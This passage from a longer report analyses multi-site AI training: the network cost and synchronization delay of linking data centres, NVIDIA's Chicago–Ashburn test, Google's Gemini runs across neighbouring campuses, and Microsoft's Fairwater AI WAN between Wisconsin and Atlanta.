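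Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, are much more pessimistic than Epoch AI and call ordinary synchronous training over a wide-area network infeasible. Their arithmetic is compatible with Epoch AI's. They calculate that a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need links of about 10 terabits per second to exchange a full update every second, but they assume networks with far less bandwidth. Both work for the DoubleZero Foundation, and they propose using special network hardware like that already in DoubleZero's network. Their objection applies to companies that rent ordinary connections. For a company that lays its own fibre, the question is how much 6 Pbps of capacity would cost.

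### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network linking the 23 sites would cost about $410 million. Burying the fibre would cost roughly $53,000 per kilometre, or $256 million for the ring. The 120 fibre pairs would add about $33 million, and switches at the sites another $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion, so the network comes to less than half of 1 per cent of the construction cost.

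Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, also attribute most of the cost of fibre to permits and digging. They estimate that laying 1,000 fibre pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200 pairs, so a company that is already digging can add bandwidth cheaply. At Epoch AI's prices, the 22 Pbps network for the smaller batch would cost about $800 million.

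Epoch AI's estimate of the network's cost is probably too low because it includes a few million dollars for amplifiers but nothing for transponders, which convert a data centre's signals into light of the right wavelength for a long route. Patel and colleagues list transponders among the equipment that long-distance fibre needs. Epoch AI's links carry 800 gigabits per second on each wavelength, so a ring with 6 Pbps in each direction would need about 345,000 transponders. If each cost $10,000 (an illustrative price), they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would then cost nine times as much as Epoch AI estimated, but only about 4 per cent as much as the buildings.

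Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, dismiss dedicated high-bandwidth links as impractical because they are expensive and underused. They are right about the underuse, since each link in Epoch AI's ring transmits for only about 0.2 seconds in every 5 if nothing overlaps. That would be a serious waste for someone renting a few hundred chips, but the owner of $150 billion worth of racks loses far more from idle racks than from idle links.

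The time needed to build the network could be a bigger problem than its cost. A ring through many states needs permits from all of them, and Patel and colleagues stress that laying fibre takes time. In 2024 they considered about 5 Pbps reasonable between campuses in the same region and 1 Pbps between regions. A company could still use all 23 sites before its network was finished, but at 1 Pbps Epoch AI's run would take 25 per cent longer.

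### NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn

NVIDIA has tried the same approach on real hardware. In *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*, NVIDIA reports training its Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Oracle's cloud business ran both data centres, and a signal took 21 ms to make a round trip between them.

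The split run kept over 96 per cent of the single-site speed. The chips achieved 51 per cent of their theoretical peak at one site and 49 per cent at two. Because the number of chips stayed the same, the small loss probably came from the distance and the changes engineers made to cope with it.

The method cuts long-distance traffic in three stages:

1. The chips at each site add up their gradients, and each chip ends up with the total for one slice.
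2. Each chip exchanges its slice with its counterpart at the other site.
3. The chips at each site share the finished slices among themselves.

The software also splits the exchange into small pieces and sends them while the chips are still calculating. The 4 per cent loss therefore includes the benefit of this overlap, whereas Epoch AI's 4.5 per cent assumes no overlap.

NVIDIA did not publish the test's duration, the batch size or the link's bandwidth. Without the last two, readers cannot check the result against the synchronization formula. A short test would also reveal little about rare failures. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in a good result because it sells the chips and networking equipment for such clusters, and it used the post to promote new versions of its training software. It did not mention any independent check of the result.

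The test was also far below frontier scale. Epoch AI's cluster would have 1,200 times as many GPUs and train a model over 200 times larger. Even if all of the test's 3,072 chips were H100s, they would have about 0.2 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity at the end of November 2026. Other published tests can be even smaller. Dai and colleagues used 64 Huawei chips at three sites, with links over 120 km, and sent only pipeline traffic between the sites.

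Adding chips at each site would not by itself increase the traffic between sites, because each site sends one combined gradient regardless of how many chips produced it. This is a good reason to expect NVIDIA's result to hold for larger sites. A larger model, however, needs more bandwidth in proportion to its number of parameters.

Light takes about 10 ms to make a round trip through 1,000 km of fibre, so the measured delay of 21 ms suggests that the cable route is much longer than the straight line, that equipment along the way is slow, or both. If delays on Epoch AI's 4,800 km ring were also twice as long as calculated, one synchronization would take 240 ms and add 5.1 per cent to training time instead of 4.5 per cent.

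Meta tested this way of dividing the work on far more chips than NVIDIA, but over short distances. Salpekar and colleagues measured recovery from failures on 98,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings, with only gradients crossing between them. One step took about 20 seconds on average, so an exchange of 220 ms would have added about 1 per cent. NVIDIA's test covered 1,000 km but used only about 3,000 chips, so neither test combined the scale with the distance.

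### Lost data, slow chips and failures

The synchronization formula assumes that data flow freely at both ends of a link. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) simulated gradients from a distant site arriving during a burst of local traffic. Each of the two sites had 32 GPUs, and a signal took 5 ms to travel between them. The burst filled the switch's memory, so the switch dropped about 91 per cent of the incoming packets. The sender learned of the loss only after a long delay and had to resend most of the data, so the transfer took 32.5 ms instead of 19.8 ms.

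Epoch AI's design allows about 1 ms per exchange for packets damaged by random errors in the fibre, but this figure excludes packets lost in collisions during bursts of traffic. Scazzariello and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, propose holding such packets in spare memory at the destination until the burst has passed. In simulated training, this shortened each step by up to about 5 per cent, so collisions could add roughly as much delay as the total Epoch AI calculated. They might add less on Epoch AI's ring, where neighbouring sites are about 200 km apart on average and a sender would notice a loss sooner.

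Patel and colleagues point out that a single chip running 10 per cent slower than the rest, called a straggler, slows the entire run by 10 per cent. A run at ByteDance fell from 40 to 30 per cent of peak speed as more chips slowed down, until engineers removed the slow chips and restarted it. In a linked cluster, a whole site can become the straggler, for example if it has older chips or must cut its power use during a heatwave.

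The remedy is to give a slower site less work. If one campus has 100,000 GPUs and another has 75,000, the second takes a batch three quarters the size of the first, and its gradient gets less weight in the average. Epoch AI would also reduce a site's work when its local grid is short of power. It cites an estimate that the American grid has 76 GW of spare capacity for data centres that throttle their chips for 22 hours a year. Adjusting the workload helps with lasting differences between sites, but not when a chip slows down unexpectedly in the middle of a step.

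Linked sites also complicate checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which a run can restart. Epoch AI lists this as one reason a company would prefer to train on one campus if it could get enough power there. But identical copies of the model at every site are useful backups. Salpekar and colleagues save a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, and only one copy of the model has to write it. When part of the cluster fails, the replacement chips fetch the current state directly from a healthy copy. They contribute a gradient of zero for the step they missed and rejoin the others at the next step.

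The same method could work between sites. At 4 to 10 times the size of the parameters, the full training state of a 72-trillion-parameter model would take up at most about 1.4 petabytes. A 6 Pbps link could carry that in two seconds, although loading it into the chips would take longer.

Failures are a much harder problem at 10 GW. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs implies one about every 30 seconds on 3.7 million. The lower failure rate that Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs implies one about every 80 seconds, assuming eight GPUs per server. Even with Salpekar and colleagues' improved method, each failure stalls the run for three minutes, so the next would occur before the run had recovered. To keep lost time near 5 per cent, engineers would have to cut each stall to between 1.5 and 4 seconds.

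At that scale, failures would delay training far more than the fibre would. Moving all the chips to one campus would not help much, because they would break just as often there. Linking the sites adds the risk of a cut cable, but because the links form a ring, one cut would leave all 23 sites connected in a line, and the run could continue at a lower speed.

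## Google's Gemini runs across neighbouring data centres

Google has trained Gemini models in several data centres at once since the first version in 2023. These were complete training runs for commercial products, so they are better evidence than a design on paper or a test with 3,000 chips. They show that the method works in practice, but Google's technical reports do not give the distances between the data centres, so the runs do not show how far apart the sites can be.

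### What the technical reports disclose

*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPUv4 chips in multiple data centres. Google groups these chips into SuperPods of 4,096. The team used model parallelism within each SuperPod, splitting a single copy of the model across many chips, and data parallelism between SuperPods. A data centre therefore needed only one SuperPod to take part. Training was synchronous, and the software overlapped communication with calculation as much as possible. The team considered Google's network fast enough for this but gave no figures for its bandwidth or delay.

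Kryś and colleagues count Gemini 1.5 (2024) as another multi-site run. The Gemini Team reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it trained the next generation using synchronous data parallelism across multiple pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, again in multiple data centres. The team does not say how many pods it used. Two would have 17,920 chips, and ten would have 89,600.

According to the Gemini 2.5 report, hardware faults interrupted the training run several times an hour. Google's new software drops the group of chips with the fault and continues at about 97 per cent of full speed until the group recovers. Each fault loses tens of seconds, rather than the ten minutes or more it would have taken to wait for working machines. Recovery is several times faster than with Meta's improved method, but still too slow for Epoch AI's 10 GW cluster.

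The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the run computing. The rest of the time was split about evenly between reconfiguring after faults and rare cases in which the automatic recovery failed. About 4.5 per cent of the steps were repeats or rollbacks, so the chips spent around 89 per cent of the run on steps that advanced the model.

None of these figures measures how much the distance between sites slows training. A chip waiting for gradients mid-step may still count as computing. Unlike NVIDIA, the team did not publish a comparison with a single-site run. It also left out the batch size and bandwidth needed to apply the synchronization formula.

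The word "datacenter" can mean a single building, so if all the pods were in different buildings on one campus, the Gemini runs used only one site. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, said that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites with multiple clusters in each, which suggests separate campuses. However, Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Both statements could be true if Google linked campuses but used a modest number of chips at each.

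### Two groups of campuses

The best public account of where Google could run such a cluster is from 2024, when Patel and colleagues identified two regions where it had built several AI campuses close together. In the first region, Council Bluffs, Iowa, and the Nebraska cities of Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and Lincoln, Nebraska, is about 50 miles (80 km) away. Google was upgrading the fibre between them. The second region is central Ohio, around Columbus.

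The short distances between neighbouring data centres add almost no delay. Light takes about 0.12 ms to travel through 24 km of fibre and 0.4 ms through 80 km, compared with 24 ms for Epoch AI's 4,800 km ring. Even if the cables were twice as long as those shorter distances, the delay would stay under a millisecond. The sites still need enough bandwidth to exchange gradients, but extra fibre is cheaper to lay over shorter routes.

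The infrastructure sections of Google's technical reports give no locations, so the connection between Gemini and these campuses is an inference. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a possible user of five of them and lists no user for Lincoln or Lancaster.

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each campus separately. The figures below for the western group come from its *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln*, and those for Ohio come from *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster*. Epoch AI updated them between August and October 2026.

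| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | TPU generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs (East) | 237 MW | 339,000 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 | v4, v5e, v5p |
| Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 | v6e, v7 |
| **Iowa and Nebraska** | **852 MW** | **837,000** | |
| New Albany | 333 MW | 324,000 | v5e, v5p, v6e |
| Columbus | 303 MW | 332,000 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
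| Lancaster | 137 MW | 130,000 | v5e, v6e |
| **Central Ohio** | **773 MW** | **786,000** | |

Each group has about three quarters of the computing capacity that Colossus 2, the largest single site, had for most of the second half of 2026. Together the groups have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 had even after its expansion at the end of November.

The sums are probably too low. They leave out the older western part of Council Bluffs, where Patel and colleagues counted nearly 300 MW of IT power in 2024 and believed that at least one building held many TPUs. The New Albany entry does not yet include a fifth building, which looked almost complete in May. Epoch AI's separate figure of 453 MW for Google in New Albany at the end of August probably includes that building. Using it would bring the Ohio total to 893 MW. The newsletter article *Meta's Prometheus and Google's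 Central Ohio AI Cluster* also counts four Google campuses in the area, one more than Epoch AI lists.

### How the groups compare with the largest site over time

Epoch AI dates each building, so the same sums can be calculated for earlier years. The last row uses Epoch AI's projections for the Google campuses and, for the largest site, its June 2026 projection for Meta's Hyperion.

| Date | Iowa and Nebraska | Central Ohio | Largest single site |
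|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | 257,000 | 141,000 | 100,000 (Colossus 1) |
| End of December 2025 | 368,000 | 665,000 | 470,000 (New Carlisle) |
| Early October 2026 | 837,000 | 786,000 | 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) |
| End of July 2028 | 2,016,000 | 1,030,000 | 3,700,000 (Hyperion) |

In January 2025, the Iowa and Nebraska campuses together had about 2.5 times the computing capacity of the largest single site. If a government had capped facilities at the size of Colossus 1 that month, Google could still have trained across a group of campuses with a combined capacity well above the limit, because the largest of them, Papillion, was only as big as Colossus 1. Since then, the largest single site has grown faster than either group and has overtaken both.

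These comparisons depend heavily on Epoch AI's assumptions about Google's chips. In June 2026, its estimates for the same campuses totalled about 510,000 H100-equivalents in Iowa and Nebraska and 520,000 in Ohio, while New Carlisle had 820,000. Almost none of the increase since then comes from construction, because both sets of estimates appear to count the same buildings. For example, an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* put the same four buildings at 207,000 H100-equivalents and 339 MW. Their estimated computing capacity has since risen by more than half, while their estimated power has barely changed.

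For sites that do not hold the record, Epoch AI expects its computing estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Adding up several sites would reduce the error if some estimates were too high and others too low. But these estimates all moved in the same direction, probably because Epoch AI makes similar assumptions about which TPUs Google installs at each site. On the June estimates, the western group, with about 183,000 H100-equivalents, would still have been well ahead of Colossus 1 in January 2025. Ohio, with about 437,000, would have been slightly behind New Carlisle in December 2025.

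### Installed capacity and the size of a run

A single training run would use only some of the chips in a region, because Google also needs chips to answer users' queries, run experiments and serve cloud customers. Epoch AI does not check whether the campuses have a network that lets all their chips work together.

The mix of chips also limits the size of a training run. Google trained Ultra entirely on TPUv4 and Gemini 2.5 entirely on TPUv5p, but the western campuses contain at least five types of chip. Council Bluffs (East), Omaha and Papillion have the same estimated power, yet Council Bluffs has 3.4 times the computing capacity of Papillion because its chips are newer. Google could give the slower campus a smaller share of each batch, as engineers do with unequal GPU sites. If it prefers to use one type of chip per run, its largest possible run in the region is much smaller than 837,000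 H100-equivalents.

Neighbouring campuses can also share a power problem. According to the Ohio newsletter article, Google's and Meta's data centres there are both in the territory of the same utility, AEP Ohio. In August 2026, the fifth building at Google's Columbus campus had its roof, all its backup generators and five cooling towers, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to open until July 2027, when a 100 MW transmission upgrade is due. Linking sites a few miles apart helps a company that has run out of land or substation capacity at one campus, but if the whole regional grid is short of power, the company has to look further away. Patel and colleagues suggested that Google could link its two regions, which are roughly 1,100 km apart, slightly more than the distance in NVIDIA's test.

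### The 2024 forecasts

Epoch AI's data now allow a rough check of four forecasts that Patel and colleagues made about these campuses. They expected the Iowa and Nebraska group to reach gigawatt scale by 2026, which was about right. The group has 852 MW of IT power, or about 1,020 MW in total at the overhead ratio of 1.2 that Epoch AI usually uses for Google.

Patel and colleagues also expected the Ohio group to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025. By then, the AI buildings that Epoch AI tracks had 686 MW of IT power, or about 820 MW of total power. With the fifth building at New Albany, the group would have passed 1 GW of total power around August 2026, about eight months late. The forecast could have been more accurate if it included ordinary cloud capacity, as it may have.

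Lincoln has the least power of the four western campuses, although it was forecast to be Google's largest individual site. Its second building, due in October 2027, will bring it to only 283 MW. It could still grow much larger, because a planning document for the site shows seven phases.

They also wrote that Google would be able to train at gigawatt scale across multiple campuses in 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, neither group of campuses had 1 GW that year, even counting overhead. The two groups together had about 1,240 MW of IT power at the end of December, so a gigawatt run would have needed nearly all the chips in both regions and a fast connection between them.

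### Google's move to larger sites

Google is building a much bigger campus in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Google Fort Wayne* projects that the campus will have 863 MW of IT power and 2.9 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2028. The campus is one of the first to use a new Google design that is larger and has more cooling. No building was operating on 19 August 2026, but Epoch AI expected the first to open about three months later.

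On these projections, Fort Wayne alone would have almost 50 per cent more computing capacity in July 2028 than the four Iowa and Nebraska campuses together, with three quarters as much power. The computing figure depends on chips that Google has yet to install, and Epoch AI's June projection for the site was only 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The power figure is more reliable, and it would give Fort Wayne about twice as much power as Google has at New Albany, even counting the fifth building there.

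Epoch AI's *Goodnight* describes an even larger project in Claude, Texas, with a projected 1,006 MW and 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. The project is weaker evidence about how Google plans to train Gemini, because Epoch AI marks Google's role as owner and user as speculative, though its sources include a press release about a Google investment in the same county. Epoch AI also expects the site to use NVIDIA chips, whereas Google trained the Gemini models described above on TPUs. Google may intend the site for cloud customers, and it could then raise the baseline for a cap without adding to Google's own training capacity.

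Google would be the company most likely to keep its sites small if linking campuses removed the need for very large ones, and until recently it did keep them small. In mid-June 2026, Epoch AI's series included 13 operating Google sites with a total capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, twice that of the largest site in the world. The largest of the 13, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000.

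But Google chose many of these locations before the AI boom. It began clearing land for the Papillion expansion in 2020 and had work under way at New Albany, Omaha, Columbus and Lancaster in 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT's release. The size of those campuses is therefore weak evidence of what Google would build once it needed far more computing power and already knew how to link sites. Fort Wayne, which Google chose to make large, is better evidence.

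Google is also still expanding the older groups. At Papillion, the shell of a fourth building was mostly complete in May 2026 and the steel frame of a fifth was going up. At Council Bluffs, Google has cleared land for what look like two more buildings, and Epoch AI expects two more at Omaha by July 2028. Google could also combine a larger site and a larger group in one cluster. Fort Wayne is about 220 km from Columbus, and if Google linked it to the Ohio campuses in 2028, together they would have about 1,720 MW of IT power on current projections, twice as much as Fort Wayne alone. Epoch AI's records don't indicate that Google plans to do this, but the example shows why a company that can link its sites still gains from enlarging each one.

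Linking campuses may have delayed Google's own large sites. Without it, the company might have needed a campus the size of New Carlisle by 2025. This delay would have slowed the growth of the world's largest site only if Google would otherwise have set the record and no other company did. But Amazon and SpaceXAI set new records while Google spread its chips over more than a dozen campuses. Linked training would slow the growth of the largest site only if every company that could afford to build it held back, and Google is no longer holding back now that it has Fort Wayne.

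## Microsoft's Fairwater network and OpenAI's training across sites

Microsoft has connected two of its Fairwater AI data centres, in Wisconsin and Georgia, which are about 700 miles (1,130 km) apart. They are much larger than Google's linked campuses, which may be only a few miles apart. For most of the second half of 2026, the two Fairwater sites together had slightly more computing capacity than any single site in the world. Microsoft built the connection so that one training run could use both sites, but it does not appear to have named any model trained that way or published a measurement of how well the method works.

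### The two sites

The Georgia site, Fairwater Atlanta, is in Fayetteville. The data-centre company QTS built it, and Microsoft leases it and owns the chips. It opened in October 2025 as the largest AI site in the world. Two more buildings opened in June 2026 and brought it to 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

Microsoft started up the equipment at its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in April and announced on 23 June that the first building was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates the building's size at 369 MW and 446,000 H100-equivalents. At the usual overhead ratio of 1.2, that comes to about 443 MW of total power. Lockwood, whose website collects technical notes on AI supercomputers, believes the building is a 450 MW project Microsoft had announced earlier, which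 supports the power estimate.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Wisconsin now had "the world's most powerful supercomputer". The Wisconsin site was smaller than both the Atlanta site and Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Smith may have meant a single building, because the one in Wisconsin has more computing capacity than the first two in Atlanta combined.

### The AI WAN

Microsoft calls the long-distance optical network between its AI sites the AI WAN (wide area network). It carries only AI traffic over dedicated fibre. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports that the company added over 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in one year. Some of the cables are new, and others are ones Microsoft already owned and repurposed, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The addition increased the company's total fibre mileage by more than 25 per cent.

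A fibre mile usually means one mile of a single strand, and a long-distance cable contains many strands. If Microsoft counts this way, 120,000 fibre miles would be enough for about 85 pairs of strands between Wisconsin and Atlanta. But the new fibre serves the whole country, so only part of it connects the two sites.

Neither announcement gives the network's bandwidth. The only public figure comes from Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, who said in a keynote at the company's 2025 Build conference that the AI WAN supports "up to 400 terabits of network bandwidth". Lockwood quotes the passage. Guthrie presumably meant terabits per second, but he did not say whether the figure was for one link or the whole network. It may also be out of date, because he spoke before Microsoft announced the 120,000 miles of fibre. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability,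 and high availability* puts the long-distance capacity of the company's entire cloud network at more than 4 petabits per second, ten times as much.

Most of the traffic in a training run never reaches the AI WAN. Tensor-parallel traffic can stay within a rack of 72 GPUs. An Ethernet network joins the racks into one cluster and gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second, so 500 GPUs could fill the AI WAN's 400 terabits per second. Atlanta has about 300,000 GPUs, if each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The chips at each site therefore have to add up their gradients locally and send one combined result, as they did in NVIDIA's test.

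Gradients may not cross the AI WAN at all. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* says that pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning, evaluation and generating synthetic data can happen elsewhere. In that case the network would mostly carry copies of the model and batches of generated data, and a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter. The article gives no source for this, and its author wrote parts of it with OpenAI's GPT-5.

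Microsoft's descriptions suggest joint training. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, spoke of "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, described training in a way that matches synchronous data parallelism. But Microsoft also lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the network's workloads, so Speirs's "one job" could include phases that run at different sites.

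### Why Microsoft linked them

Microsoft says it trains across several sites because large training jobs are "quickly outpacing the power and space constraints of a single facility". It acknowledges that communication with a distant second site is slower, but says the supply of land and power has made it necessary to spread the work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same explanation.

Microsoft picked the Atlanta site for its reliable grid supply, which let it leave out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs. This saved money and shortened construction.

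The claim that one facility would have been too small is weaker, because SpaceXAI had 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 alone by June 2026, nearly as much as the 1,005 MW at Microsoft's two sites together. Microsoft also plans to have more than twice the two sites' current combined power at Mount Pleasant, where it has plenty of land. According to Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant*, the first Fairwater development covers 315 acres, and Microsoft has bought about 1,900 acres in the area. The main constraint was probably how much power Microsoft could get at each site by a particular date. It could get 636 MW in Georgia and 369 MW in Wisconsin by mid-2026, but might have waited years for a gigawatt at either.

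Russinovich also said that nobody had yet run into the problem of training across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. But two years earlier, Google had reported training Gemini in multiple data centres. His statement could still be correct if he meant regions hundreds of miles apart, because Google has never published the distances between those data centres.

### How long an exchange would take

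The synchronization formula from Epoch AI's 10 GW design also applies to Microsoft's link. With two sites, the signals travel there and back, about 2,250 km if the cable is straight. For a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and with 400 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction:

$$t_{\text{sync}} = 2{,}250 \times 5\ \mu\text{s} + \frac{10^{12} \times 16}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 11\ \text{ms} + 40\ \text{ms} = 51\ \text{ms}$$

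How much the exchanges slow a training run depends on how long the chips calculate between them, which Microsoft has not disclosed. The table gives estimates for three hypothetical models, each trained on every chip at both sites for 100 days. The estimates use the same assumptions as Epoch AI's design: the chips average 30 per cent of their peak speed, the batch grows with the square root of the amount of training data, and the exchange does not overlap with calculation. The third model comes from that design.

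| Parameters (active per token) | Batch (tokens) | Calculation per update | Exchange at 400 Tbps | Added time at 400 Tbps | Added time at 100 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (all) | 0.79 billion | 6.6 s | 0.05 s | 1% | 3% |
| 10 trillion (1 trillion) | 0.79 billion | 6.6 s | 0.41 s | 6% | 24% |
| 72 trillion (4 trillion) | 0.40 billion | 13 s | 2.9 s | 22% | 87% |

The 700-mile distance barely slows training, because the 11 ms delay is at most 0.2 per cent of the calculation time in all three cases. Bandwidth limits the size of the model. At 400 Tbps, the link is easily fast enough for a model with one trillion parameters but too slow for one with 72 trillion. Microsoft says it designed the sites to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, but each exchange would take four seconds even for a model with 100 trillion.

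The last column is there because the two sites may have to share the 400 Tbps with other traffic. Smaller batches would also increase the slowdown. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, 63 million tokens, even the one-trillion-parameter model would take about 10 per cent longer to train.

Microsoft probably has enough fibre for a link faster than 400 Tbps. Epoch AI's design assumes about 50 Tbps per pair of strands, so 400 Tbps would need only eight pairs, or 11,000 fibre miles. Keeping the added time for the largest model at 5 per cent would require about 1,800 Tbps. That would take 36 pairs, or about two fifths of the fibre Microsoft added, and much more transmission equipment at both ends.

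Digging a completely new route between the sites would also be a relatively small expense. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre, it would cost about $60 million, compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the capital cost of the two sites.

### Has anyone trained a model across both?

When Microsoft opened its Atlanta Fairwater site, it wrote that Fairwater sites in different states would train new models together and finish in weeks what had taken several months. It could not have tested this with the two Fairwater sites, because the Wisconsin site only started operating five months later. Microsoft may have used Atlanta together with older supercomputers on the same network, but it did not report doing so.

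Neither of the two posts about the network names a model trained across sites, or gives the number of chips used in such a run or its speed relative to training at one site. The June 2026 announcement from Mount Pleasant doesn't mention training across sites. That same month, *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, described the Wisconsin site as connected to the one in Georgia but didn't name a model.

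The most recent evidence is Cisco's (2026) announcement in October that Microsoft had put systems with Cisco's P200 chip into production. Cisco sells these systems for linking AI sites, and their large buffers address the packet losses that Scazzariello and colleagues simulated. Eight systems of 51.2 Tbps each could handle 400 Tbps. However, the announcement includes no training result, and Anand Ramakrishna, the Microsoft executive quoted in it, mentions only "cloud and high-performance services".

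The lack of a published result is only weak evidence that no run has taken place. AI companies rarely disclose where they train their models, and the two sites had been able to work together for less than eight months by the end of November 2026. But without a published result, NVIDIA's test is still the best published measurement over a comparable distance. Microsoft's spending on the Fairwater link is good evidence that its engineers expected the link to be useful.

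### The pair compared with the largest site

Epoch AI estimates that the pair passed 800,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and 1.2 million in June. The 2027 and 2028 rows are based on its projected opening dates for Wisconsin.

| Date | Atlanta | Wisconsin | Both | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 388,000 | none | 388,000 | 388,000 (Atlanta) |
| Mid-April 2026 | 388,000 | 446,000 | 834,000 | 690,000 (New Carlisle) |
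| July 2026 | 769,000 | 446,000 | 1,215,000 | 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) |
| End of November 2026 | 769,000 | 446,000 | 1,215,000 | 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) |
| Late February 2027 | 769,000 | 889,000 | 1,658,000 | at least 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) |
| Mid-May 2028 | 769,000 | 4,528,000 | 5,297,000 | 4,528,000 (Wisconsin) |

The pair's lead in July was 9 per cent, far less than the error in the estimates. Not all of the pair's capacity is available for one training run, because Microsoft's network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own model developers and its Copilot products, and the chips both train new models and run finished ones for users. However, both sites use the same generation of NVIDIA chips, so Microsoft does not have Google's problem of combining several types in one run.

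Other sites could make the linked cluster larger. Microsoft says that Atlanta is connected to earlier AI supercomputers but does not identify them. Epoch AI's June 2026 data includes two likely candidates, Microsoft's Goodyear site and Project Osmium, which together have about 360,000 H100-equivalents. If both were on the network, the cluster would have had nearly 1.6 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 at the end of November.

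These figures allow a rough upper estimate of how much the link held back the largest site. If Microsoft had been able to put all its Fairwater chips in one place, that site would have had 1.2 million H100-equivalents and raised the world record by 9 per cent from July until late November, when Colossus 2 would have overtaken it. The real effect was probably smaller, because Microsoft would have needed a gigawatt of IT power at one location by June 2026, and no company had that at the time.

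Linking the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites will add proportionally less capacity if Microsoft completes Wisconsin as Epoch AI expects. Wisconsin added 58 per cent to Atlanta's capacity in 2026, but Atlanta would add only 17 per cent to Wisconsin's in May 2028. Microsoft would then also have to enlarge its other sites to get a large benefit from the AI WAN.

### Fifteen more buildings at Mount Pleasant

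The Wisconsin campus is also the largest single site planned anywhere. In January 2026 Microsoft asked Mount Pleasant to approve 15 more data centres totalling 8.7 million square feet, according to Torres (2026), *Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centers to equal 40 Walmart Supercenters*. The village's planning commission unanimously approved the site plans on 21 January. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Mount Pleasant Approves Site Plans for 15 Microsoft Data Centers* (2026) reports that the village board did the same five days later, with little opposition from residents.

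Oladimeji (2026) reported that nine of the buildings would have nearly 580,000 square feet each, and that six more, directly to the north, would have about 568,000 each. The land was originally meant for a factory complex, but the electronics manufacturer Foxconn built much less than it had planned.

Epoch AI's projection of 2,263 MW includes the nine southern buildings but not the six northern ones. The southern buildings would add 1,526 MW, or about 170 MW each, to the first two Fairwater buildings. If the northern buildings had the same power per square foot, they would add another gigawatt, bringing the whole campus to about 3.3 GW of IT power.

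The dates are much less certain than the plans. Epoch AI expects the second Fairwater building to open in February 2027, based partly on a Microsoft statement from March 2025 and on the time between the start of work on the two buildings. But Microsoft said in June 2026 that it would complete its second facility in 2028. Equipment in the first building came online about two months before the announcement of completion. If the second building follows the same pattern, it would start operating in late 2027 at the earliest, and the pair would still have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027 instead of nearly 1.7 million.

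Epoch AI's date for the next nine buildings, May 2028, is even less certain. Contractors were still grading the land in May 2026, and Epoch AI added an average construction time of two years. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Microsoft could build the 15 data centres over the next decade. Microsoft seems unlikely to finish nine of them in the same year as a building it began much earlier, unless it speeds up considerably.

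Electricity might not arrive in time either. Epoch AI cites a plan by MISO, the regional grid operator, for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant. That is more than enough for the first two buildings, which need about 880 MW including overhead, but all eleven would need about 2,700 MW.

The forecast of 4.5 million H100-equivalents also assumes newer chips. With chips like those now in the first building, 2,263 MW would support about 2.7 million.

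If the nine buildings open late, New Carlisle, with 1,925 MW planned for 2028, would be the largest site by power that year. The largest site's IT power would then grow 1.5-fold a year from November 2026 instead of 1.7-fold. The slower growth would be due to the pace of construction in Wisconsin, not the AI WAN.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a commercial model, across several data centres before either Fairwater site opened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says the company trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural. Lockwood notes that OpenAI has also confirmed using multiple clusters, and ZenML's project summary, *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, lists multi-cluster training among the new techniques the run required.

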